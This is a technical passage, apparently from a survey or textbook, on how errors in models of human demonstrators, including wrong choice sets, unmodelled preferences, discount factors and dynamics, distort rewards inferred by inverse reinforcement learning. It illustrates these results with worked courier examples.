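Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator leads to only a slightly wrong inferred reward. They parameterise the reward by θ and measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log loss from predicting the demonstrator with the learner's model instead of the true one.

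The first result is negative. For any set of recorded continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, except in a tiny interval around each recorded action. In those intervals the probability density rises sharply, but only if the demonstrator has one particular true reward. The learner's model has no such spikes, so the learner misses this evidence about the reward and can infer one far from the truth, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, since someone has to choose the demonstrator's quirks after seeing the data. The density peaks at each recorded action, but the intervals are so narrow that the demonstrator would hardly ever act within them.

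Their second answer is positive:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where θ\* is the true parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the divergence is an average over the states that the demonstrator visits. Because the left side is squared, halving the bound on the error itself takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. With unlimited data, the learner picks the reward θ̃ that minimizes L(θ), the average log loss of its model when it assumes reward θ. At the true reward θ\*, L exceeds the loss of a perfect model by exactly the KL divergence. The learner's model can't beat the perfect model, so L(θ\*) − L(θ̃) is at most that divergence. Strong log-concavity makes L(θ) exceed L(θ̃) by at least (c/2)‖θ − θ̃‖², so (c/2)‖θ\* − θ̃‖² is also at most the divergence, which gives the bound.

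The condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that this can happen in an ordinary setting, a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

A smaller c allows a larger error in the penalty. For the courier with a lawn penalty of 3, c can be at most about 0.07 if β = 1 and 0.004 if β = 5. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of about 0.5 if β = 1 and 2.3 if β = 5. On the square diagonally beyond the lawn, none of her choices depends on the penalty, so c would have to be zero there. Hong and colleagues require the condition to hold in every state, so it fails even in this small yard. With unlimited data, the argument would work if the condition held on average over the states she visits.

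Skalse and Abate object that the log-concavity condition is opaque and that Hong's team leaves open whether it normally holds. They also object to assuming that a single reward fits the data best and to using squared distance. Hong's team concedes much of this, calling the uniqueness assumption strong and warning that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

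In their experiments, however, small errors in the model of the demonstrator went with small errors in the inferred reward. In three simulated grids, the learner had to infer the value of a goal from demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play.

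They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings, used it as the demonstrator, and moved the learner's model in steps from near-optimal play towards the network itself. The error in the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position shrank without sudden jumps as the model improved. The lack of jumps is the informative result, because the error had to be small at the end, when the model and the demonstrator were identical. Researchers modelling real people don't have the correct model to move towards, and may improve theirs in one respect while making it worse in another.

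### Worst cases and measured cases

Different measures of error explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the theorem that almost perfect predictions of behaviour can still lead to the largest possible reward error. Both theorems hold for the near-tie between muffin and cake. If the learner reverses a true preference of 0.02 points, the divergence is about 0.0002 and c is about 0.25, so Hong's bound allows an error of 0.04, which is the actual error. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the same mistake scores 1, the maximum.

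The range of possible rewards explains more of the difference. In Hong's experiments, the learner had to find one number, such as a goal value between 1 and 4, which rules out potential shaping and reversed preferences. Skalse and Abate's worst cases need a much wider range of rewards, such as a neural network can represent. Chan's team also used small sets of rewards, but their models of behaviour were often badly wrong, and their log loss penalises confident mistakes severely.

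Skalse and Abate describe how a theorem could bridge the gap by covering likely rewards instead of all rewards. One would find a set that contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, make the learner choose from that set, and prove that the model is ε-robust within it. The inferred reward would then be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Someone would still have to justify the set with evidence about what people want. Villin and colleagues restrict the demonstrator's mistakes instead. They prove that if some reward close to the true one would fully explain the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers about as well as that behaviour would, apart from sampling error. This covers a person who slightly misunderstands the task, but not the courier who avoids the lawn out of habit, because the penalty that explains her behaviour is far from her true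 penalty of zero.

Even when the error in the learned reward grows gradually, performance in deployment may not decline gradually. Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward parameters because they could not bound performance in an unknown environment, where the dynamics may amplify a small difference between the learned and true rewards. A more demanding experiment would use rewards with many parameters, human models whose errors were not deliberately designed, and a test environment that differs from the one in the demonstrations.

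It would still need a true reward to compare against. In Lunar Lander and the delivery game, the experimenters chose the reward, and the participants had to adopt it. These experiments show how well a method recovers a goal that someone has been given, and even then people may pursue something slightly different, as with the door that was not quite open. When people pursue their own goals, researchers can check how well a model predicts their behaviour, but many different rewards can produce accurate predictions.

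## The assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses

A learner can only choose among the answers its designers have given it. Most theorems therefore assume realizability, meaning that the truth is one of those answers. The assumption takes three forms:

- Reward realizability: the demonstrator's true reward is one that the learner can represent. This fails if she cares about something the learner does not record.
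- Policy realizability: some policy open to the learner behaves exactly as the demonstrator does. This fails if a robot on wheels learns from a courier who climbs steps.
- Choice-set realizability: the options the learner thinks the demonstrator had are the ones she really had. This fails if the learner's map shows a short cut she has never heard of.

If the true reward is in the class and the learner has the right dynamics and behavioural model, it can compute a policy for every reward in the class, and the demonstrator's policy will be among them. Her policy may also be among them when her true reward is not in the class, because a different reward can produce exactly the same behaviour. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary reinforcement learning, where any class of environment models or value functions can be converted into a class of policies of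 the same size, but not the other way round.

### A preference the learner cannot see

Suppose a courier chooses every morning between two streets. Market Street takes 5 minutes, has traffic lights and is noisy. Mill Lane takes 7 minutes, has no lights and is quiet. She loses 1 point per minute and 4 points for a noisy street, and doesn't care about lights, so Market Street is worth −9 to her and Mill Lane −7. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes Mill Lane on 88% of mornings.

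The learner records minutes and traffic lights but not sound. It is given β and the penalty for a minute, and must estimate the penalty w for lights. In its model Market Street is worth −5 − w, so w = 4 fits the 88% exactly, although the true value is 0. The learner's 95% confidence interval for w runs from about 3.4 to 4.6 after 100 mornings and narrows to between 3.94 and 4.06 after 10,000.

Now the courier moves to a town with a quiet 5-minute street that has lights and a noisy 6-minute street that has none. The quiet street is worth −5 to her and the noisy one −10. A route planner using the learned reward scores them −9 and −6, so it sends her down the noisy street. Observing her for another 10,000 mornings in the old town would not have prevented this.

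Records from streets where noise and lights don't occur together could expose the mistake. Suppose the courier also chooses between a noisy 5-minute street and a quiet 7-minute one, neither with lights. She takes the longer one 88% of the time, and the learner's model predicts 12%. But if the learner also estimates how much each minute matters to her, it can fit both pairs of streets perfectly by assigning no penalty to lights and a reward of one point to every extra minute she walks. To rule this out, it would need data from a third pair, such as two quiet streets of different lengths.

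### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, observed the same mistake with real people. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's rewards could depend on the movement's efficiency and the distances to the table and the laptop. The team asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance to the person. From one starting position, some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot became highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

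The team's remedy is to estimate β along with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. If the best-fitting β is low for every reward in the class, none of those rewards makes the behaviour look deliberate, and the robot can stop and ask. This works only if the weights of each reward have a fixed overall size, because doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

The method correctly identified most of the clear cases. When people were keeping the robot away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right reward. When they were keeping it away from their bodies, from a different starting position, confidence was low for every reward. In the ambiguous case, pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation, because some people took paths that ignored the laptop. More data helped here only because the paths varied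 in a way that the courier's mornings on two streets do not.

Bobu and colleagues also covered corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it is moving. The robot compares the push u with the smallest push u\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on human effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u\* and β̂ is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident. That is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so β̂ is low and the robot learns little from the push.

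In a test with 12 further participants, this method had significantly lower regret than a fixed β when people corrected something the robot had no feature for. When the robot did have the feature, the difference was not significant. Participants also reported less unintended learning, though they did not feel that the robot understood the task any better. The method does not add the missing feature, so the robot still cannot learn what those corrections were meant to teach.

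Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a low β̂ can come from either a missing feature or a demonstrator who breaks the Boltzmann model, and that their method cannot distinguish the two. A high β̂ when the true reward is outside the class is more worrying for a safety argument, because a large enough class will nearly always contain some reward that explains a single demonstration well.

### Options the demonstrator never had

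A learner with all the right features can still be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered a cheaper, larger bag will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

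Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the best option was available to the demonstrator and by how the assumed options overlap with the real ones. They simulated each type in four grid worlds containing lava, with 24 trials per type. Regret in the table is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Could the demonstrator choose the best option? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
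|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some others | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | Some real ones missing, some others added | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| No | All the real ones and some others | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| No | Some real ones missing, some others added | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most errors did not change what the robot did. Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. Suppose the demonstrator would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first. Swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. This is an average over many robots, so we can infer little from it about any one of them. Real mistakes may also be more common in one direction, since a designer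 with a complete map will tend to assume people know about options that they don't.

The last row contains the catastrophic cases, with a regret of up to 24.7. For example, a courier who knows only a 10-minute street and a 12-minute street takes the first. The robot assumes that she chose among streets of 6, 8 and 10 minutes. Because she took the longest of these, it infers that she likes long walks, when she actually prefers short ones. If the robot's list had also included the 12-minute street, it would at least have had evidence that she rejected a longer walk.

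Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the last row less likely. This reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. In another of their simulations, the demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had considered every route worth taking under some reward. The robot's list contained all her real options, and the regret was still 0.666. These results all come from simulations, most with randomly generated choice sets. The easiest error to handle is one where the demonstrator does something the robot had assumed was impossible, because the robot can then fall back on a safe default.

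### The least bad reward in the class

When no reward in the class fits, a standard learner still returns one. Maximum likelihood picks the reward with the lowest average log loss on the recorded choices, but that reward may predict other choices very poorly.

Suppose the learner records only travel time, and half its data come from choices between the noisy 5-minute street and the quiet 7-minute one. The other half come from choices between two quiet streets of 5 and 7 minutes. The courier takes the longer street 88% of the time in the first pair and 12% in the second, which averages 50%, so the best fit is a penalty of zero per minute. A planner using this reward would score a quiet 5-minute route the same as a quiet hour-long one, although the second is 55 points worse for the courier.

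The best fit also depends on where the data came from. If 60% of the records involve the noisy street, the best fit is a gain of 0.15 points per minute, and the planner picks the longest route it can find. If 40% do, the best fit is a loss of 0.15 points per minute, and the planner picks the shortest route. The courier's preferences are the same in both cases. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rate would apply here, but it only describes how quickly the learner approaches the best reward in its class.

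In this example the poor fit would give a warning, since the model predicts no better than a coin toss. A good fit isn't reassuring either if a planner is going to optimise the result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that an output is truly acceptable and s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward. Take α = 0.7, a short answer that is acceptable 80% of the time with s = 0, and a long answer that is acceptable 60% of the time with s = 1. The learned rewards are 0.56 and 0.72, so a system that maximises r switches to the long answer and lowers the true acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. The paper constructs a similar case in which the reward looks predictive during training.

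The outcome is milder if the demonstrator differs from the learner's model only in how random her choices are. Villin and colleagues show that the demonstrator's own shortfall then grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the shortfall to a quarter.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two problems that are often both called "misspecification". Behavioural misspecification means the assumed decision model did not produce the behaviour, as with the courier who keeps to an old habit. Statistical misspecification means the learner's functions cannot represent what they are supposed to estimate, as when a network is too small to capture how often the courier takes each street.

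The paper's error bounds have separate terms for estimating the policy and for approximating the value function, so an engineer can see which part needs more data or a larger function class. They have no term for behavioural misspecification, where the demonstrator doesn't choose actions the way the model assumes. The logarithm of the policy always fits as a reward, so the learner can estimate the reward implied by the model more and more precisely even if that reward is not the demonstrator's own.

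The example of the courier who dislikes noise has neither fault on the old streets, because she follows the assumed decision model and the learner represents her choices exactly. The learner has wrongly attributed her dislike to traffic lights, but this matters only on streets where noise and traffic lights don't occur together.

### When the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does

Policies can be missing from the class for physical reasons. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-driving cars that cannot read hand gestures at a junction and humanoid robots whose limbs differ from a person's. Even a robot of the same model as the one in the demonstrations may have worn joints.

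If the demonstrator's policy is not in the class of policies the learner considers, the error from plain copying can grow in proportion to the length of the task. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure this error as the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions of complete trajectories. When the demonstrator's policy is in the class, the distance after n demonstrations is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This bound does not depend on the length of the task. When the policy is not in the class, the best available policy might be at a distance of 0.001, while plain copying returns one at around 0.1 on a task of 100 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a loss for each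 step can avoid this growth in general. Another estimator avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

A learner that can practise in the environment may do better, because it can find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are expensive. Practice alone is not enough, though. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zeyu Jia and colleagues that, without further assumptions, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of steps H, even if the learner can ask the expert how good any action is. They therefore introduce a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. For a current policy π and a reward r, they compare two possible improvements, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits:

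E[max over all actions a of A(s,a)] − max over policies π′ in the class of E[A(s,π′(s))].

A(s,a) is the advantage of action a, or how much better it is than what π does in state s. The completeness error is the largest value of this difference over all policies and rewards in the learner's classes. If there is a ramp beside the courier's steps, a robot on wheels can do nearly as well as she does, and the error may be small. If the steps are the only way to the door, the error is large.

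With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's shortfall is at most

H × (completeness error) + H² × (planning error) + H√(log|R| / rounds),

where |R| is the number of rewards in the class. More computation shrinks the last two terms, while the first stays. With H = 100 and between 0 and 1 point per step, a completeness error of 0.02 costs at most 2 points out of 100. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues count the condition as approximately met if the error stays below some constant as tasks get longer, but a constant of 1 would make the bound 100 points, which rules out nothing. An engineer would need the actual number, and it is a worst case over every policy and reward in the two classes.

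The theorem drops policy realizability but still requires reward realizability, meaning that the true reward must be in the class. It also does not account for tasks in which nobody could recover from a mistake, such as walking along a cliff.

The experiments compare starting points for the learner's practice runs. An existing method starts them from states in the demonstrations, but a robot gains little from practising at the top of steps it can't climb. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead started from states the learner could reach. In a simulated maze where a barrier blocked the expert's path, theirs was the only method with practice runs to solve the task. It also sped up learning when the learner's simulated limbs had different lengths and joint ranges from the expert's. In these tests, the starting states came from the best policy the learner could achieve, which a designer would not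 normally have, although the team also tested worse policies.

### What the demonstrator knows and the learner does not

People also respond to things that change from day to day and that nobody records. Rawat and Rust explain how economists build this into the model. The full state is a pair (s, ε), where the observer sees s and only the decision maker sees ε. Three assumptions then make the problem manageable:

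- The hidden part adds to the reward, so that an action is worth r(s,a) + ε(a).
- Once the visible state is known, today's ε provides no information about tomorrow's, and it does not affect where an action leads.
- Each ε(a) follows the Gumbel distribution, which gives the familiar exponential formula for the choice probabilities.

Street noise could easily violate the second assumption. Suppose a crew drills on Market Street for weeks at a time, on half of all days, and the street is otherwise quiet. The courier takes Mill Lane on 88% of drilling days and 12% of quiet ones, or 50% overall. The learner without a microphone now infers a traffic-light penalty of 2 and predicts 50% every day, which is always wrong. It also treats 1,000 trips as 1,000 independent observations, when they may cover only ten spells of drilling and quiet, so its confidence intervals will be far too narrow.

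Economists can relax these assumptions, but doing so makes estimation harder. With normally distributed shocks, the formula no longer applies, and the computer has to approximate the probabilities numerically. Methods for shocks that persist over time are still burdensome, according to Rawat and Rust. Bayesian methods can simulate the hidden variables along with the unknown parameters, which relaxes both the Gumbel and the independence assumptions. All of these approaches still need someone to specify how the hidden variable behaves. An economist who suspects drilling can model it, but otherwise may never discover it from the data.

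### Whether a large neural network solves the problem

A large enough network can approximate almost any reward that depends on its inputs, which reduces the risk that the class is too small. But it cannot make up for an input that nobody recorded. If the inputs include street names but not the reason the courier avoids Market Street, the network can still learn that she avoids it. That predicts her choices well in the old town but doesn't help in a new one.

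A larger class also requires more data. Bobu and colleagues' robot considered 19 sets of reward weights and 9 values of β, or 171 combinations. For a class of 171 policies, Rohatgi and colleagues' bound requires about 1,600 demonstrations to come within 0.1 of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. For a class containing every setting of a network with a million 16-bit weights, it requires about 2.2 billion. In practice, networks often learn from much less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

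The theorems about neural networks also assume realizability. Rawat and Rust describe a recent estimator, GLADIUS, whose guarantee of finding the best solution assumes that the networks can represent the true value functions exactly. Another family of methods lets the network grow with the dataset, but the proofs require it to grow at a particular rate.

The biggest drawback of a network that can represent any reward is ambiguity, because it can also represent all the wrong rewards that fit the behaviour, including the logarithm of the policy. Researchers usually choose among the rewards that fit by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for waiting to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this choice is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while its rewards and its predictions for new conditions are wrong.

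Suppose the true penalty for waiting on a noisy street is 4 points per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To remove that penalty and still fit the courier's behaviour, the model has to add a 36-point penalty for turning into the street and a 40-point bonus for leaving it. If the road layout changes so that the same turn leads to a quiet street, the model still applies the 36-point penalty.

Bobu and colleagues propose exploring a robot that starts with a few features and moves to a more expressive class, which requires more data, only when its confidence is very low for every reward it has. That low confidence can reveal that a small class is inadequate, a signal the robot would not get from a network that fits everything from the start.

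## The assumption that dynamics and discounting are known

Inferring a demonstrator's preferences from her actions requires assumptions about what she expected those actions to lead to and how much she cared about later results. If either assumption is wrong, a learner can infer the wrong preferences, even from a perfect record of her choices.

### True dynamics, estimated dynamics and beliefs

Suppose a courier can cross a river by a bridge, which always takes 20 minutes, or by a ferry, which takes 10 minutes when on time and 40 when late. She cares only about her average crossing time. The ferry is late one day in ten, so it averages 13 minutes, but she believes it is late half the days. That would make the average 25 minutes, so she takes the bridge.

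The ferry's true probability of being late can differ from the learner's estimate and from the courier's, but proofs often use one symbol for all three. If the learner has measured the ferry's record perfectly and assumes the courier knows it too, it will infer that she dislikes the ferry at least as much as 7 extra minutes of travel. More data on the ferry will only make it more confident in this conclusion. If the learner instead shared her false belief, it could explain her choice without inferring this dislike, but it would also send the robot over the bridge. The learner therefore needs her beliefs to infer what she wants, but it needs the true dynamics to plan how to achieve it.

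Behaviour alone does not reveal what an agent believes about the dynamics. Fully describing the courier in the yard example takes 901 numbers: one discount factor, 60 rewards and 840 transition probabilities. Her policy provides only 45 numbers. Economists usually close this gap by assuming rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust note that they often treat the discount factor as known too.

Researchers can recover a decision-maker's beliefs if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues, who estimated what professional tennis servers believe about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. The reward was hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it), and the team restricted the form the beliefs could take. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023) also takes the reward as given. It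 uses a near-optimal expert's choices to estimate the dynamics when logs cover too little of the environment for ordinary estimates to work.

A learner can also model beliefs and rewards together if it gets a different kind of data. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people want a robot to reach the same goal but disagree about the best way to get there, so they choose differently between short clips of its behaviour. The learner assumes that each person judges a clip by its reward plus the value they expect to follow. It recovers the same reward from both people, although at least one of them is wrong about the environment. The simulated people followed the learner's choice model exactly, which real people may not do.

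### Two theorems about small errors

One might hope that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove that nothing guarantees this. Write f_γ for a behavioural model with discount factor γ, and f_τ for one with dynamics τ. Their results concern ε-robustness, which requires the inferred reward to be within ε of the true one in every case:

- If f_γ is invariant to potential shaping with γ, and γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5.
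- If f_τ is invariant to next-state redistribution with τ, and τ₁ ≠ τ₂, then f_τ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_τ₂ for any ε below 0.5.

The discount theorem requires an environment in which actions affect what happens next. Apart from that, both theorems hold however close the assumed value is to the true one, and optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising demonstrators all satisfy their invariance conditions. On Skalse and Abate's scale, almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of being within 0.5 of the true reward would be little better than choosing a reward at random. The dynamics theorem also applies to the ferry. The relevant dynamics there are the ones the courier believes in, because those produced the behaviour, so a learner that knows the river perfectly can still have the wrong τ.

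To illustrate the discount theorem, suppose a courier can go straight from the depot to the door, which earns 5 points, or stop at a pharmacy on the way. The leg to the pharmacy earns nothing, and the leg from there to the door earns 6. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the route with the stop is worth 5.4 and she prefers it by 0.4 points. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she stops on 60% of trips.

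The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and looks for rewards that give the stop an advantage of 0.4 at that value. One such reward assigns −85.6 to the first leg, 100 to the second and 5 to going straight. At 0.91, the stop is worth −85.6 + 91 = 5.4, which is 0.4 more than going straight. At the courier's own discount factor of 0.9, the stop is worth only 4.4, so going straight is better under this reward. A robot that also plans with 0.91 will behave as she does, because using the same wrong discount factor in learning and planning cancels the error. If an engineer later corrects the discount factor to 0.9 without relearning the reward, the robot will start to skip the pharmacy.

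The threshold of 0.5 comes from pairs of opposite rewards. A courier with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight to her destination for 0 points or make a stop, which gives her 90 points for the first leg and −100 for the second. Both routes are worth 0 to her, so she takes each half the time, and so does a courier with exactly the opposite reward. The learner therefore infers the same reward for both couriers. At a discount factor of 0.91, the route with the stop is worth −1 under one courier's reward and +1 under the other's, which puts the two rewards at the maximum distance of 1. The inferred reward must then be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

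The dynamics theorem works in the same way. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate's slippery grid, a courier who steps east on ice slides off to one side 31% of the time, while the learner assumes 30%. Her choices show that she values a step east at 1 point and waiting at 0. She may get 1 point for any progress east, straight or sideways. But a reward of 61 points for a straight step and −139 for a slide fits just as well at the learner's rate, because 0.7 × 61 − 0.3 × 139 = 1. At the real rate, 0.69 × 61 − 0.31 × 139 = −1, so a planner with this reward and the correct dynamics would wait instead of stepping east.

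Both reversals need large rewards. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor overturns the 0.4-point preference only if the second leg is worth more than 40 points, and an error of 0.01 in the slide rate overturns the 1-point preference only if straight steps and slides differ by more than 100 points, so each threshold is 100 times the preference. Designers who could rule out such rewards would have some protection, but in some applications the true reward may be that large. A driver may care a million times more about avoiding a collision than about saving a second, in which case an error of one in a million in the collision probability is enough to cancel out the benefit of saving a second.

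### Errors that estimation bounds do cover

The sample-size theorems show that better estimates of the dynamics bring the learner closer to its target, which is consistent with this because they measure a different error. Metelli and colleagues' bound only ensures that each reward in the true or estimated feasible set is close to some reward in the other. In the pharmacy example, the courier's true reward of 6 points for the second leg is close to a reward of 5.93 points, which fits at 0.91. The reward with the 100-point leg is also close to one that fits at 0.9, which gives the first leg −84.6 points instead of −85.6. The two sets are nearly the same, but a learner can still choose a reward from one of them that is far from the courier's own.

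Other bounds concern how well a reward explains the log. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) analyses a learner that first estimates the dynamics from recorded data and then fits a reward using that estimate. The gap between the true likelihood and the one the learner maximises is limited by

E[ ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ],

the error in the estimated next-state probabilities, averaged over the states and actions that the expert visits. Errors in places where the expert never goes don't count towards this average, although a robot that plans with the learned reward may go there.

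### When demonstrator and learner face different dynamics

A further kind of bound concerns how well the robot performs. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study an expert who acts in one environment and a learner that acts in another, such as a self-driving car that learns from recordings made in a different model of car. The learner does not know the expert's dynamics. It looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations came from its own environment, it loses at most

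γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × d,

where |R|max is the largest absolute reward. The mismatch d is found by adding up the differences in next-state probabilities for each state and action, and taking the largest total.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 90d, and no loss can exceed 20. If ice makes a step go wrong one percentage point more often, d is 0.02 and the limit is 1.8. Once the shift reaches about 11 percentage points, the limit reaches 20 and no longer rules out any loss. The result doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorems, because it compares the performance of policies and doesn't require the learned reward to be close to the true one.

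The theorem also assumes that some policy in the learner's environment can match the expert's visits. Viano and colleagues' test for this checks whether a system of linear equations has a solution.

Matching the expert's visits can be the wrong goal even where it is possible. In an example from the paper, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, and both states are permanent. The expert always aims for the good state but ends up in the bad one, say, 10% of the time. The learner's actions never fail, so to match the expert's visits it has to choose the bad state on one trip in ten. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 and −1, this lowers its expected discounted return by 1.8. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, and the loss here does grow in proportion to d, but the bound for this case is 18.

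Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move, and the learner must still match the expert's visits. In the example, if α is 0.9, the opponent accounts for all the bad outcomes, so the learner always aims for the good place and the loss disappears. But the method's general guarantee is weaker than the ordinary method's. The limit grows by 2(1 − α)|R|max/(1 − γ)², from 18 to 38, which is well above the largest possible loss.

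The 2021 tests used simulated grids in which the expert's moves went to a random square up to 20% of the time. The ordinary learner got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one performed nearly as well as a planner that knew the true reward. With little or no mismatch, the robust learner was sometimes slightly worse because it was too cautious. The main comparisons used the best-performing of four values of α, which a designer could not pick in advance without knowing the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half the estimated mismatch, so the designer still needs a rough idea of the expert's dynamics. If 1 − α is too small, performance again declines steadily as the mismatch grows, while setting it too large reduces performance slightly.

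Later work has mostly changed what the learner tries to match. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) addresses the problem that some of the expert's state transitions may be impossible for the learner. It trains an "advisor" policy in the learner's environment to aim for reachable states close to the expert's, and the learner imitates the advisor. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) considers a learner that trains in a simulator while the expert demonstrates in the real environment.

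Villin and colleagues' method instead seeks out environments with different dynamics, because the differences help narrow down the reward. These differences are informative if the learner knows both environments, but they cause errors if it wrongly assumes that the dynamics are the same.

### Where the assumption is close to true

The rules of a board game fix where each move leads, and experienced players know them. But as Rawat and Rust point out for chess, the position at a player's next turn also depends on the opponent's reply, which nobody knows in advance. On a road network, a left turn always leads to the same street, and the learner can take this from a map. But a traveller's choice of route also depends on the traffic she expected, which the map doesn't contain. Engineers who have measured a factory robot carefully may know its dynamics almost exactly until its joints wear or someone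 hands it a heavier part.

Medicine is much harder. A doctor's choice of drug depends on how she expects the patient to respond, and the learner can estimate responses only for treatments that doctors gave to similar patients. If she prescribes a weaker drug because she overestimates the risks of the stronger one, the learner will underestimate how much she cares about curing the patient.

In markets and traffic, the dynamics include other people's reactions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who used consumers' behaviour under the existing high tax to estimate their preferences. To predict the effect of a lower tax, they computed a new market equilibrium for each tax rate, because a tax cut changes how people buy and trade cars. Robots can cause similar changes. If a company's whole fleet learns to take the ferry, the queue may grow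 so long that the bridge is faster.

The discount factor is uncertain even in simple settings. Skalse and Abate note that reinforcement learning researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy. Estimates of people's discount rates also vary widely. A 2002 review by Shane Frederick and colleagues listed studies with implied annual rates from −6% to infinity, and a 2009 meta-analysis by Marco Percoco and Peter Nijkamp also found a wide range.

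A single discount factor may not describe people. Much behavioural research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with the value of a reward t days away divided by 1 + kt. With k = 1, someone offered 10 points today or 15 tomorrow takes the 10, because the 15 are worth 7.5 to her now. Offered 10 points in 30 days or 15 in 31, she waits for the 15. The first choice implies a daily discount factor below 2/3 and the second implies one above it, so a learner that assumes a constant factor will misread at least one of the choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable when demonstrators discount non-exponentially. Their paper on sensitivity leaves open whether the discount theorem has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting.

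Designers can sometimes estimate the discount factor instead of assuming it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour can identify the discount factor if beliefs are accurate and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. They also cite a proof that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors.

### Data from an environment that has since changed

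Even if everyone's beliefs are accurate when the data are collected, the environment can change before the robot uses the data. Suppose the ferry was late every other day last year, so the courier was right to take the bridge. This year a new boat is late only one day in ten. If an engineer updates the dynamics and reruns the learner on last year's trips, the learner will make the same mistake as before and infer a dislike of ferries worth at least 7 minutes. The learner should interpret old choices with the old dynamics and plan with the new ones, which is possible only if someone has kept a record of the old dynamics.

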